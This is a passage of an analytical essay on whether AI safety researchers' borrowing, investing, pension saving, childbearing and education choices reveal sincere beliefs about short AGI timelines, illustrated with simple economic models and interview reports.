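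*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) presents an earlier model that gives people another motive to save. In the model, households receive AI labour in proportion to their wealth, so they want to be rich when it arrives. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) points to a different difficulty, that economic growth "is not really one thing". A person who expects AI to bring medical treatments that no one can buy today might save for them, even if she also expects to be much richer.

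Other critics doubt that traders have thought about the question. One commenter on the 2023 post argued that most traders have no estimate of the probability of transformative AI, and that the few who have one control too little money to move prices. Another reported that nobody at Jane Street, a large trading firm, makes multi-year bets on interest rates with the firm's money. Chow and colleagues would answer that somebody should have noticed a mistake of this size, because it leaves at least $1 trillion to be made in US government bonds alone.

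Whether anyone could collect that money is less clear. A trader who expects AGI in 2030 can bet on rising rates by shorting long-term bonds, but she profits only if many other people come to share her view before then. If AGI arrives first, her winnings are worthless to her because she is dead or no longer needs money. For the same reason, nobody would buy the position from her the day before AGI, and a buyer a year earlier would face the same problem. She can still spend more of her own money, but it would take millions of ordinary savers doing the same to affect the world's supply of savings, and most of them have probably never heard of AGI timelines.

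This reply is strongest if AGI arrives suddenly and leaves money worthless. If AI progresses visibly for several years first, early investors have time to profit as opinion changes. They also have a reason to want the profit if they think wages might disappear while money still matters. Low rates are therefore moderate evidence that investors don't expect a gradual, visible approach to AGI, and weak evidence about whether they expect a sudden one. In either case, low rates don't show whether a researcher who disagrees with investors is sincere.

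The argument does imply that the researcher should borrow while rates are low. In an example from Chow and colleagues, someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction next year gains by borrowing at any real interest rate below 100%. They suggest AI safety as one use for the money. Unlike a bet on rising rates, a loan benefits the researcher even if rates never rise, because she gets the money at the start.

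Nobody will lend to the researcher in the earlier example at the government's rate. In November 2026 the US Treasury was paying 2.58% above inflation to borrow for five years. If she could borrow at that rate, she should start once she thinks catastrophe is 12% likely, rather than 34%. Anyone whose estimate falls between those figures can sincerely believe that the market is wrong about AI and still have good reason to turn down a personal loan.

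Shorting bonds partly avoids this problem. Chow and colleagues mention that Paul Christiano, the safety researcher who made the Olympiad forecast with Yudkowsky, had written publicly that he was, or had been, short 30-year government bonds. They challenge others to do the same if short timelines are their true belief and "not merely a belief in a belief". By their estimate, a three-percentage-point rise in rates would cut the value of one fund of long-term inflation-protected bonds by 60%, while a fund that makes the opposite bet with triple leverage would gain 162%. But a 162% gain over ten years is only about 10% a year, roughly what people hope to earn from shares.

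Christiano's trade is an example of a researcher putting money behind a view, but it is ambiguous evidence of a timeline. People also short government bonds when they fear inflation or public debt, and the bonds can fall for those reasons. A 30-year Treasury bond sold in August 2020 was trading at about 48 cents on the dollar in July 2026, so anyone who had shorted it out of fear of AI would have made a lot of money whether or not they were right about AI.

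### Shorting the market

Cowen advises people who expect AI to do enormous damage to short shares. He argues that they should expect the damage to show up in prices, and can hedge against it. The blog Model Thinking published an essay on this argument in November 2024, part of which appears in Climateer Investing's *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025). According to the essay, the chance of doom doesn't affect how an investor should divide her savings among safe bonds, an AI share and a non-AI share.

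The reason is easiest to see with only one kind of share. The standard formula for the fraction of savings to hold in it is

(m − r) / (k × v),

where m is the expected yearly return on the share, r is the return on bonds, v is the variance of the share's return and k is the investor's aversion to risk. The chance of doom is missing because extinction makes shares and bonds equally worthless. It gives her a reason to save less, but no reason to change what she holds. She should go short only if m is below r, meaning that she expects shares to do worse than bonds in the worlds where she can still spend the proceeds.

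Some pessimists do expect that. A person who thinks AI will cause a visible disaster, such as a war or a collapse in employment, years before anything worse might reasonably bet on falling prices, and Cowen's question is a fair one for her. The formula also assumes that the risks of owning shares stay the same from year to year, which is doubtful if AGI is coming. But many pessimists expect AI companies to make huge profits first, because an AI that could overpower humanity could also do a great deal of valuable work. Someone who shorted $10,000 of AI shares would lose $20,000 if the shares tripled before the catastrophe, though her broker would probably close the position long before then.

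Strange Loop Canon makes the same point about timing, and suggests that pessimists instead keep renewing long-dated put options, which pay out if prices fall and can lose only what the buyer paid for them. This avoids margin calls from a broker, but at an assumed 3% of the insured sum a year, ten years of cover would cost 30% of that sum. The blog also proposes, half seriously, that a pessimist with a few million dollars ask a bank to design an "AI Collapse Linked Note". Few researchers have that much money, so the absence of such notes from their portfolios is not evidence about their beliefs.

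### Buying AI shares

People who expect AGI soon more often buy AI shares than bet against them, and some have made a lot of money. Strange Loop Canon accepts that buying the shares is acting on a belief that AI will be big, but objects that the "deadly" part "is explicitly not being bet on". On this view, a rise in Nvidia's share price supports at most the forecast that AI will be big.

Even the first half is hard to infer from a portfolio. An investor may buy Nvidia because she expects AGI by 2030, or because she expects companies to spend heavily on chips for a decade without reaching AGI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of people who sincerely believe in short timelines own extra AI shares, and so do 65% of similar people who work near the industry but don't share the belief. An observer who was 50% confident that an investor sincerely held the belief would become 52% confident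 after learning that she owned extra AI shares.

A believer in AGI need not even expect the stock market to rise. If dividends grow as fast as the economy, the price of a share is its dividend divided by r − g. Putting in the Ramsey rule for r gives

price / dividend = 1 / (ρ + (σ − 1) × g).

If σ is 1, prices are 100 times dividends whether the economy grows at 2% or 30%. If σ is 2, the ratio falls from 33 at 2% growth to about 3 at 30%, because people discount future dividends much more heavily when growth is faster. Chow and colleagues conclude that share prices are a poor gauge of expectations about transformative AI. The shares of AI companies could still do well if their dividends grew much faster than the economy, but predicting that requires forecasting who will collect the profits as well as when AGI will arrive.

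Fear of losing one's wages is another reason to own AI shares. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models investors who buy them as insurance. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write everything except the preface and most of an appendix. He reports that the agents made minor mathematical errors, so the paper's figures are better treated as illustrations than as estimates.

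In the model's main example, a "singularity" is a sudden leap in AI that raises the economy's total consumption by half but halves the typical household's share of it. The household therefore consumes 25% less (1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75). At the example's level of risk aversion, an extra dollar is then worth about 3.2 times as much to the household as before. Dividends from AI shares rise to 3.2 times their old level, while dividends from other shares rise by a fifth. Because AI shares pay the most when the household most needs money, it is willing to pay a high price for them. The table gives prices as multiples of yearly dividends.

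| Yearly chance of a singularity | AI shares / other shares, no extinction risk | AI shares / other shares, if 20% of singularities cause extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 / 9.8 | 10.2 / 9.7 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 / 11.1 | 13.8 / 10.6 |
| 1% | 26.5 / 13.3 | 20.5 / 12.0 |

If the yearly chance of a singularity is 1%, the household will pay twice as much per dollar of dividends for AI shares as for other shares. Yet 1% a year adds up to less than 10% over a decade, which most AI safety researchers would call a long timeline. An investor can therefore hold a lot of AI shares as insurance against a singularity that she thinks is unlikely but would ruin her. Extinction risk makes the shares less attractive, because the insurance is useless if she dies. If two people are equally worried about their wages and equally unsure about dates, the one with the higher p(doom) should value AI shares less.

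The shares can't cover the whole loss either. In Chen's model, much of the profit goes to founders and early investors, whose holdings the public can't buy. A safety researcher at an AI company may get some of that private stock as part of her pay, which would leave her better insured than an outsider, whatever either believes about AGI.

An investor's behavior after the shares have risen would distinguish these motives better than the purchase does. Someone who bought them as insurance should keep them while her job is at risk, whereas someone who expects catastrophe or abundance within a few years has reason to sell and spend the money soon, on herself or on a cause. An observer would need to see her spending as well as her brokerage account, and would still have to allow for people's tendency to spend some of any large gain.

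## Retirement saving

Pension contributions are a better guide than shareholdings to how long people expect to need their money, because each contribution means spending less now in order to spend more decades later. Shareholdings show only which companies an investor expects to do well. AI safety researchers have talked more openly about their pensions than about their debts. Nobody appears to have published a survey of how they save, so the evidence consists of interviews, forum comments and a secondhand anecdote from a party.

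### What researchers say about their pensions

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025), an article in The Atlantic, reported that he puts nothing into his 401(k), the usual American workplace pension. "I just don't expect the world to be around," Soares said. In another interview, in October 2026, he said that he still has a 401(k) from his time as an engineer at Google but has not contributed for a decade, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity*. He puts the chance of human extinction within the next ten years above 50%.

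Soares therefore stopped saving for retirement around 2016, when AI risk got far less attention. He can't have stopped to publicize the book he later wrote with Yudkowsky. If he had saved $10,000 a year, at 5% after inflation, he would now have about $126,000. But he stopped when he left Google, and nobody can keep paying into a former employer's plan. Many people would save less after moving from a large technology company to a non-profit, whatever they thought of AI. He also still has the old account. Emptying it early would normally cost him a 10% penalty as well as income tax. Someone certain of extinction would gladly pay that, but Soares says he doesn't think extinction is inevitable.

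Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, gave Wong a similar reason. Tangermann retold the story in *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement* and wrote that Hendrycks expected humanity to be gone by the time he retired, a stronger claim than anything Wong quoted from him.

Hendrycks had given a different reason two years earlier, in Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023). He thought the long-run risk of catastrophe was substantial and wanted his money to be "more liquid", so he was not paying into his 401(k). He had in mind disasters he might survive, such as an AI-enabled war. That is a reason to keep savings outside a 401(k), and someone who expects to need cash in a crisis may hold more of it than other people do.

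Marketplace also spoke to Anton Korinek, an economist who studies AI, and his wife Sharon. They had not opened a college savings plan for their two children because they expected AI to become smarter than most people. They were also taking an expensive extra holiday. Their forecast removes the reason for a college fund, but it could also justify saving more for the parents' old age.

*No-one in my org puts money in their pension* (Tobes, 2024) is the only report about a whole workplace. At a London party in 2022, an alignment researcher (someone who tries to make AI systems do what people intend) told Tobes that none of his colleagues took more than the minimum possible pension, and that they all doubted they would need it. Tobes did not name the organisation, and warned that the essay's stories came from a "so so" memory. The title overstates the story, since a minimum pension is still a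 pension. British employers also enrol most of their staff automatically, so people who have never thought about AGI or retirement often end up at the minimum too.

Several readers replied that they were still paying into their pensions, and another regretted every contribution. In a separate discussion, *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you*, one person said they were still saving for retirement but had begun to spend more freely, throw more parties and donate only to reducing existential risk. A sceptic who looked only at this person's pension would miss these changes.

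In November 2026 Business Insider asked six people who work on AI safety how they handle their money. Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?* summarises their answers.

| Person | Stated risk from AI | Retirement saving |
|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | Over 50% chance of extinction within ten years | None for a decade |
| David Krueger, who runs the non-profit Evitable | Over 50% chance of extinction, possibly within five years | Spends no time planning for it |
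| Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who founded Balsa Research | About 70% chance of catastrophe or extinction in his lifetime | Still plans for it |
| Roman Yampolskiy, a computer science professor | 99.9% chance of extinction within a century unless humanity changes course | Pays in the maximum |
| Adam Gleave, who runs the research non-profit FAR.AI | 15% chance of catastrophe or extinction over several decades | Saves more because of AI |
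| Andreas Kirsch, formerly of Google DeepMind | Catastrophe on the scale of Covid-19 quite likely within five years without precautions | Has not changed his plans |

The details about Krueger's planning and Yampolskiy's contributions come from *Σύνταξη ή Αποκάλυψη;* (2026), an account of the same interviews in the Greek newspaper Ημέρα. Krueger's answer is ambiguous because a person who never thinks about his pension may still have an employer who pays into one.

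Yampolskiy, the most pessimistic of the six, saves as much as he can. He explained that a 99.9% chance of extinction leaves a 0.1% chance of survival, and he would prefer not to be poor if he survives.

### How much a pessimist should save

Consider a researcher whose life has two periods, work and retirement. She earns 1 while working, saves a share s of it without interest, and has nothing else to live on later. Let π be the chance that her savings will be both usable and needed. Either catastrophe or abundance lowers π. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to what she has to spend, as in the earlier examples, she should choose s to maximise

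ln(1 − s) + π × ln(s).

At the best choice, the last dollar she saves is worth as much to her as the last dollar she spends, so 1 / (1 − s) = π / s. This gives

s = π / (1 + π).

| Chance that savings will be usable and needed | Share of income saved |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 25% | 20% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% |

Lowering π from 100% to 50% cuts her saving by only a third. She never stops saving, because the less she has put aside, the more each further dollar would help her if she reached old age. A commenter under *Rational retirement plans* reached a similar conclusion without the algebra.

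Few people save half their income, since retirement is usually shorter than working life and costs less. If the researcher would save 15% of her income with no fear of AI, then by the same reasoning she would save about 8% when π is 50% and 1.7% when it is 10%. Likewise, in the surveys, people who feared nuclear war or expected to die young saved less.

By this formula, Yampolskiy's 0.1% would justify saving only a thousandth of his income, far less than the maximum. But he has a better case for saving than the one he gave, because 0.1% is the chance that humanity survives a century, and he'll want his pension long before then. If the risk is the same every year, a 99.9% risk of extinction over a century is about 6.7% a year, which gives humanity a 50% chance of surviving ten years and a 25% chance of surviving twenty. In the simple model, a 25% chance would justify saving a fifth of his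 income, or about 4% if he would otherwise save 15%. His forecast also assumes that humanity doesn't change course, so he may think the real chance of survival is higher.

The same arithmetic gives Yampolskiy and Soares about the same risk over the next ten years, yet one pays in the maximum and the other pays in nothing. Other income could explain part of the difference. If the researcher can count on a public pension or an inheritance worth a fraction y of her present income, she should save

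s = (π − y) / (1 + π),

or nothing at all if π is below y. With y at 20%, she saves 40% of her income when she is sure to need the money, 20% when π is 50%, and nothing once π falls below 20%.

For someone with Soares's forecast and a retirement 25 years away, whether to save depends on what happens after the first decade. If the danger continued at the same yearly rate, the chance of surviving all 25 years would be about 18%, and saving nothing would be correct. If the danger passed after ten years, π could be close to 50%, and saving nothing would be a mistake. A reader couldn't tell from either 401(k) statement which of these its owner believed.

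Mowshowitz told Business Insider that he plans for retirement partly for his family's security and peace of mind, which they can enjoy now. Savings also let a researcher leave a job she thinks is harmful, or keep working for a few months after a grant runs out. People without a pension may still want savings for these purposes, so an observer would have to look at their other accounts too.

David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after global catastrophes, proposes a simpler rule in *How much money should we be saving for retirement?*. A person multiplies her normal saving by her estimate of the chance that transformative AI will not arrive before she retires. If she would otherwise save 15% and puts that chance at 50%, she saves 7.5%, close to the 8% from the formula. Denkenberger's initial calculations also suggested saving somewhat more than his rule implies. He recommends donating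 much of the money no longer saved, so someone who follows the rule might have a smaller pension without spending more on herself.

His rule assumes that savings will hardly matter in any future with transformative AI. He accepts that they might matter, but expects them to grow rapidly and the cost of living to fall. He makes an exception for people who think AI will soon automate their jobs, and many AI safety researchers might reasonably put themselves in that group.

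### Saving more because AGI is near

A second version of the model takes that exception seriously. The researcher again earns 1 now. If there is no AGI she will earn 0.5 later, perhaps from part-time work. If AGI replaces wages she will earn nothing and will have to live on her savings. In a catastrophe nothing she saved will matter. Let q be the chance of no AGI and w the chance that AGI replaces wages. She chooses s to maximise

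ln(1 − s) + q × ln(0.5 + s) + w × ln(s).

If she is sure there will be no AGI, she saves 25% and has 0.75 to spend in each period. In every row below, she puts the chance of AGI at 70%. The rows differ only in what she expects AGI to do.

| No AGI | AGI replaces wages | Catastrophe | Share of income saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 70% | Nothing |
| 30% | 10% | 60% | 14% |
| 30% | 23% | 47% | 25% |
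| 30% | 30% | 40% | 29% |
| 30% | 50% | 20% | 39% |
| 30% | 70% | 0% | 46% |

Even with a 40% chance of catastrophe, she saves more than someone who has never worried about AI. She saves the same amount as that person when she puts the chance of lost wages at about 23% and the chance of catastrophe at 47%, though some of that 47% could be abundance instead without changing the result. Under Denkenberger's rule, without his exception for lost jobs, she would save 7.5% of her income (0.3 × 25%) in every row.

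Gleave saves more because he fears that superintelligent AI will eliminate jobs. According to Ημέρα, about half of his portfolio is in global index funds, and he also has substantial holdings in companies that supply computing power and memory chips for AI. He reasons that if AI turns out to be less important than he thinks, he will lose money on those investments but have many working years to earn it back. As in the model, his shares would support him if AI eliminated jobs, and his salary would support him if it didn't. His saving is easier to interpret than anyone else's because he has stated his forecast and what follows from it, but his holdings are self-reported.

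Some people argue for saving more because AI shares might rise enormously, and others argue for saving less for the same reason. High returns mean that each dollar saved will buy more, but also that a smaller sum will be enough. In the model's future without wages, these effects cancel exactly. A researcher who cares more about avoiding poverty than the model assumes would save less if returns were high.

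Caleb Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* adds a competitive reason to save. When AI takes over all human work in his model, a household's share of the AI labour, compared with the average household's, depends on

(its wealth / average wealth)^λ.

If λ is 0, every household gets the same share of AI labour and has no reason to compete for a larger one. If λ is 1, a household that is 10% richer gets 10% more AI labour, and with it 10% more of what used to be wages. Maresca took his arrival dates from the forecasts of Ajeya Cotra, an analyst of AI timelines, and from Metaculus. With λ at 1, one-year interest rates start at 9.85% on Cotra's dates and 16.34% on Metaculus's, compared with about 3% if λ is 0. Raising λ to 4, which makes wealth matter even more, increases these rates only to 10.87% and 18.51%.

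The competition affects saving even more. Without it, households expect to be much richer later, so for the first five to twelve years they spend more than the economy produces. With competition at λ = 1, they begin by saving about 80% of output. Maresca calls these rates extreme and thinks that borrowing limits, differences in belief and gradual automation would moderate them. Because all households save at the same rate, none ends up with a larger share than the others.

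If someone expects AGI but her neighbours don't, they are not racing to save, so her extra saving would improve her position relative to theirs. If she can also borrow at rates below Maresca's 10% to 16%, his model gives her a reason to take out loans to buy assets. An observer who saw only the debt could mistakenly think she was borrowing to spend.

Maresca leaves out the possibility of extinction, which would weaken the motive to save because savers might not live to use their share of AI labour. He also assumes that wealth will buy control of AI labour, without specifying how. If λ is high, a typical salary can't buy much. With λ at 4, a household with half the average wealth would get about 6% of the average share, and saving enough to become 10% richer would raise this only to about 9%. Someone who expects a few billionaires to own everything might therefore see little reason to save.

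### Whether to use a retirement account

Jeff Kaufman's *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines* (2024) addresses people who avoid retirement accounts because they expect to be dead by retirement or not to need the money. They still save, but in ordinary accounts for flexibility, much as Hendrycks described. Kaufman thinks this is often a bad decision in the United States, even for people who are especially optimistic or pessimistic about AI.

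His main example is a Roth 401(k), into which workers pay money that has already been taxed. If they meet the conditions for withdrawal, they owe no tax on its growth. If $10,000 grows at 7% a year for ten years, it becomes about $19,700. In an ordinary account, a 15% capital gains tax would take about $1,450 of the gain. If prices rise by 3% a year, more than a third of that taxed gain only offsets inflation.

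The money is also easier to reach than most people think. Savers can move a Roth 401(k) into a Roth IRA, an account they hold without an employer, and then withdraw what they paid in without tax or penalty. Five years after opening the account, they can sometimes withdraw the growth before the usual age of 59 and a half, including through a fixed schedule of payments or a hardship exception. Missing a scheduled payment can bring severe penalties, though, and some employers don't allow any withdrawals until people leave the job.

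A commenter in *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you* argued that a Roth account should be better than a taxable one even for someone certain the world will end by 2030, because the initial tax is the same and the contributions can still be withdrawn. This holds for money the person would save anyway, but someone that certain would have little reason to save beyond the next few years.

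An employer's matching contribution can make a pension worthwhile even to someone who plans to spend the money soon. Suppose a researcher pays 25% income tax and her employer matches her contributions to a traditional 401(k) dollar for dollar. If she takes $100 of salary as cash, she keeps $75 after tax. If she contributes it, the account receives $200, which is taxed only on withdrawal. She can take the money out early and keep $130 after income tax and the 10% early-withdrawal penalty. Without a match she would keep only $65, so she would do better with the cash.

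If she has to wait until she changes jobs in two years, the matched contribution is still the better choice unless she thinks there is more than a 42% chance that money will be useless by then (1 − 75 / 130). This assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her at both dates, that the contribution doesn't grow, and that she can keep the employer's match when she leaves. Under these assumptions, the matched contribution is the better choice even for a researcher who puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 50%.

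Kaufman adds that American law protects roughly the first $1.5 million in a retirement account if its owner goes bankrupt. It also shields a 401(k) from creditors who win a lawsuit, and many means tests ignore retirement accounts. These protections are especially useful to a pessimist who has borrowed heavily. If the world survives and she can't repay, she may lose her other savings but keep her retirement account, though a court could refuse to cancel debts that she never meant to repay. Heavy borrowing is therefore compatible with saving for retirement, although a sceptic might read them as signs of opposite beliefs about timelines.

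All these rules are American. In a country where savers can't touch their pensions before old age, a believer in short timelines gives up much less by avoiding the account. Kaufman excludes money that people will need soon, for instance to buy a house.

### What pension contributions reveal

Someone who deliberately stops saving for retirement probably doesn't expect to need the money, but they could be expecting either prosperity or disaster. Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement* reports that Elon Musk also thinks retirement saving is becoming unnecessary, because he expects AI and robots to bring abundance. In Dagens PS's *AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen*, Olivia Mitchell, a pensions researcher at the Wharton business school, objects that greater prosperity from AI hardly guarantees everyone a share of it. Her objection gives people who agree with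 Musk a reason to keep saving, but it doesn't apply to Soares, who expects that humanity may not survive.

Of Business Insider's six, Soares does not save for retirement and Krueger may not. If all six are sincere, between 17% and 33% of the sincere believers in this group have stopped saving, which is near the 30% assumed in the earlier example. A journalist chose the six, probably in part because Soares had already spoken about his pension, and several run organisations or write for a living. The group is no basis for an estimate, but it makes it harder to assume that nearly every sincere pessimist would stop saving.

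Continued pension contributions reveal little about a researcher's timeline, because she may expect to lose her wages, want the employer's match or have left the default in place. They count against her sincerity only if her stated forecast leaves almost no chance that she will need the money, as the 99% from Bloom's professor does, and if making them means giving up something she would otherwise enjoy.

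Changes in contributions would be more informative than their level. If someone halved her contributions in the month she shortened her timeline, temperament or a default setting would not easily explain the change, and since hardly anyone would see it, she is unlikely to have made it for show. Employers already hold the records, so an AI safety organisation could publish its staff's average contribution rate for each year, without names, alongside their average timeline forecast and the rate at a similar non-profit in another field. The workplace that Tobes heard about could have tested the kitchen remark this way, provided it also asked its staff how they expected AGI to affect their wages.

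## Children, degrees, homes and other long commitments

Decisions about children are harder to interpret than pension contributions, because a child takes its parents' time and money from birth and usually makes them very happy long before the date of any AGI forecast. Bloom asked the professor at the festival whether he was saving for his children's education, and a blunter sceptic might ask why anyone with a forecast like his would have a child at all.

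### Having a child now, later or never

The answer depends partly on which of the four futures a would-be parent expects.

| Future | A child now | A child in ten years or so | No children |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AGI in the period | The usual rewards and costs | Harder, because fertility declines with age | The usual rewards and costs |
| AGI with catastrophe | Some years together, then an early death | Probably too late | Nobody to lose, and more time for work |
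| AGI with abundance | The child grows up in it | Better medicine might make late parenthood easy | The decision might still be reversible |
| AGI that replaces wages | Another person to support from savings | Plenty of time but no salary | Savings last longer |

Most of the public argument about having children concerns catastrophe. Wallace (2025), in *The Techno Optimist's Guide to Future-Proofing Your Child*, describes Julia Wise as a mother of three in Boston whose essay *Raising children on the eve of AI* expressed a new kind of parental anxiety. Wise argues that a reasonably happy life is better than none even if it ends early. She thinks another 5, 10 or 20 years would be "very worthwhile" for her children. Her older ones told her they were glad to be alive even if humans don't last much longer.

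The table below shows how many years a parent can expect given the forecast, if the risk of extinction is the same every year and there are no other causes of death.

| Chance of extinction within ten years | Chance that a child born today reaches 18 | Expected years of childhood | Balance if the first three years are a chore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 18 | 12 |
| 10% | 83% | 16.4 | 10.5 |
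| 50% | 29% | 10.3 | 4.9 |
| 90% | 1.6% | 4.3 | −0.1 |
| 99% | 0.03% | 2.2 | −1.1 |

In *Would you have a baby in 2024*, a forum discussion, one participant said that short timelines count against having a child for people who like the idea of children but regard the first few years as a chore. The last column scores each of the first three years as −1 for such a parent and each later year up to 18 as +1. The expected score is zero when the chance of extinction within ten years is about 90%. At 50%, roughly Soares's figure, the score favors having the child. At the professor's 99% it does not, though it might for a parent who enjoys babies.

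These scores leave out the child's own interests, which people disagree about. One reader of Nikola Jurković's essay *Mourning a life without AI* called it unethical to create a life that one fully expects to end early, though this reader also thinks creating any human life is unethical. Another reader pointed out that about half of all children used to die before 15, so if a 50% chance of early death were reason enough not to have children, it would have ruled out parenthood for most of history.

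Wise assumes that death is the worst that could happen to her children. She says she has not properly thought through dystopia or torture, and advises anyone undecided to think about them more. Someone who takes those futures seriously could have a strong reason not to have children even if they think such futures are unlikely, and others could not tell this from their p(doom).

Waiting is also a reasonable response to a short timeline. Another reader of Jurković's essay would not enjoy feeling helpless to protect a newborn from a hostile superintelligence, and looks forward to becoming a parent once AI has made the world safe. A 28-year-old who waits five years can probably still have a child at 33 without any help from AI. A 40-year-old who waits is relying on frozen eggs or on medicine that doesn't exist yet, so her delay is better evidence that she expects AGI to arrive soon and go well.

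### What people have said about their own families

Few people have described in public how AI changed their plans for children, and most of those who have are not clearly safety researchers. The most specific account is from a respondent in *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you*. He and his wife had one child and wanted a second, but they put the plan on hold indefinitely after his timeline shortened drastically in 2020. He wrote that this "sucks", and that they could have had the child by now. His answer is better evidence than childlessness alone, because he says what he wanted beforehand and when he changed his mind.

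Jurković, a Harvard graduate who was active in the university's AI safety club, had hoped to raise a family in a world like today's and now thinks he probably won't. He thinks AI will more likely than not kill everyone within 20 years. A reader objected that he could raise a family but didn't want to. By "a family" he meant raising children from birth to 18. The reader put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at roughly 1%, so they disagreed mainly about the forecast, and much less about what someone with his forecast should do.

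Catastrophe is only part of his reason. If AI goes well, he expects technology that could simulate the family life he wanted, but he finds the idea hollow. He also thinks it would be wrong to make conscious children live in a simulation of today's harsher world. So he doesn't expect to have children "in this world or the next". He gives up little by saying this while he can still change his mind.

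Other people with similar worries have had children anyway. A father of four in *Would you have a baby in 2024* said that he wouldn't decide against children because of AI risk. A parent in *Is the AI timeline too short to have children* argued that every child faces many dangers and will die eventually, so the risk of an AI catastrophe may not make a big difference. Another father, commenting on Jurković's essay, said that if the world ended tomorrow he would still have loved the two years he had spent with his son. But all three already have children, and few parents would say in public that they regret having them.

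In response to the question *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?*, a recently qualified doctor in India said they would more likely than not die before 50. The doctor still fully intends to marry and have children, despite believing the children will probably "not make it past childhood", so becoming a parent would not show that this doctor has a long timeline.

Parents may instead change how they bring up the children they have. Wise describes her approach as "more grasshopper, less ant", meaning more travel, even when it means missing school, and more of what her children enjoy. They still go to school, partly because the pandemic convinced her that they would be no happier at home, and partly because she doesn't want to be a "crackpot" who fails to prepare them for a fairly normal future. A few extra trips are consistent with her uncertainty, and hardly anyone would have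 noticed them if she had not written about them. Such changes are weak evidence of a parent's p(doom), however, because Wallace found that AI's optimists and pessimists alike are preparing for what is coming, starting with their children.

### How many children similar people have

Many AI safety researchers are young, highly educated and living in expensive cities, where people often have children late or not at all. Hoskin reported in *Abby Hoskin's Shortform* that she and her husband, both 31, were the youngest parents at Princeton University's daycare, and that the next youngest was three years older. She gave the US median age at first birth as 30, which is younger than any parent at the daycare. A researcher without children at 32 would not be unusual there.

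People usually have several reasons for the size of their family. In *My thoughts on parenting and having an impactful career*, a mother says she stopped at one child partly because another might have reduced the good she could do through her work. Her husband wanted only one for unrelated reasons, so she called the decision "overdetermined". One of Jurković's readers thought it was fine to have a child who might die at 10 or 20, but had none because they were too busy and couldn't afford much childcare. This reader would strongly consider having one if they had a million dollars.

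Suppose 50% of safety researchers who sincerely hold short timelines have no children at 35, compared with 40% of those who only profess them. If an observer is 50% confident that a 35-year-old researcher is sincere, learning that she is childless would raise that confidence to 56%, while learning that she has a child would lower it to 45%.

A gap of that size would be hard to detect even with a survey. The survey would need about 385 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 40% at the usual level of significance. Jurković estimates that there are a few hundred AI safety researchers in the world, so the survey would have to include nearly all of them. The comparison group would also have to be similar in age, education, income, city and the share of people in long relationships.

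If safety researchers do have fewer children, the reason may be that they care intensely about their work, regardless of when they expect AGI. One participant in *Would you have a baby in 2024* suggested that parenthood might be a bad idea for people doing alignment work, since it would leave them less time to help AI go well. Wise thinks it would be "corrosive" if a field came to treat forgoing children as a sign of dedication. That norm would also give people who don't believe in short timelines a reason to stay childless, or at least to cite AI as their reason.

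Climate change has produced a similar debate among far more people. Astral Codex Ten's *Please Don't Give Up On Having Kids Because Of Climate Change* cites a poll in which 39% of young people said they "feel uncertain" about having children because of it. Despite feeling uncertain, many of them may have as many children as they would have had anyway. If one in ten of them had none as a result, and the rest of the country behaved as before, births would fall by about 4%. Demographers would have trouble separating a fall that small from the effects of housing costs or later marriage.

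Astral Codex Ten also describes a speaker who tried to persuade students in Virginia to have small families for ethical reasons. People who agree with him may worry that a child would harm the climate, or that climate change would harm the child. AI safety researchers have the same two kinds of motive, concern that a child would take them away from their work and fear for the child's safety. Only the second depends on expecting a catastrophe within the child's lifetime, and a count of births doesn't show which motive people acted on.

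### What makes a commitment a good test

The doctor in India who intends to have children has ruled out any specialist training that takes more than ten years. These decisions can be consistent even though both involve long commitments, because parents enjoy a child's company throughout, while a trainee gets most of the reward at the end.

A commitment is a strong test of whether a person acts on her timeline if she spends money or time on it before the date she expects AGI, receives the benefits after that date and can't recover what she spent by leaving early. These conditions matter much more than how long the commitment nominally lasts.

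| Commitment | When the costs fall | When the benefits come | What it costs to leave early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | From birth | From birth | Parents can't leave |
| Doctorate | During the degree | Mostly afterwards | The years already spent |
| Home with a mortgage | A deposit first, the rest over decades | At once | Fees, plus any fall in price |
| Work far from one's family | At once | As the work has an effect | Little, but the lost time is gone |
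| Long research agenda | Throughout | Often near the end | Unfinished work |
| Office lease | Monthly | At once | A penalty, or a loss on subletting |
| Multi-year grant | As the funder pays | During the grant | Depends on the contract |

### Doctorates and dropouts

Jurković lists a long education among the choices that make much less sense if superintelligence arrives within ten years. The strength of that argument depends on how much of the degree remains. Suppose a doctorate takes six years, pays $60,000 a year less than a job would, and afterwards adds $40,000 a year to the graduate's salary for 30 years. She discounts future money at 5% a year. She also thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in any year and that, once it does, neither the extra salary nor the money she gave up will matter. On purely financial grounds, she should decline or abandon the degree if her chance of AGI within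 ten years is above these levels:

| Years left in the doctorate | Chance of AGI within ten years above which she should not continue |
|---|---|
| 6 | 26% |
| 3 | 70% |
| 1 | 99% |

Declining to start a doctorate is therefore weak evidence of a short timeline, especially since most people never start one. Leaving in the final year would be much stronger evidence. By the same calculation, a student can expect AGI soon and still finish her last year without being inconsistent. Many doctoral students in AI safety also do useful safety research before they graduate, which gives them a reason to stay that the calculation doesn't include.

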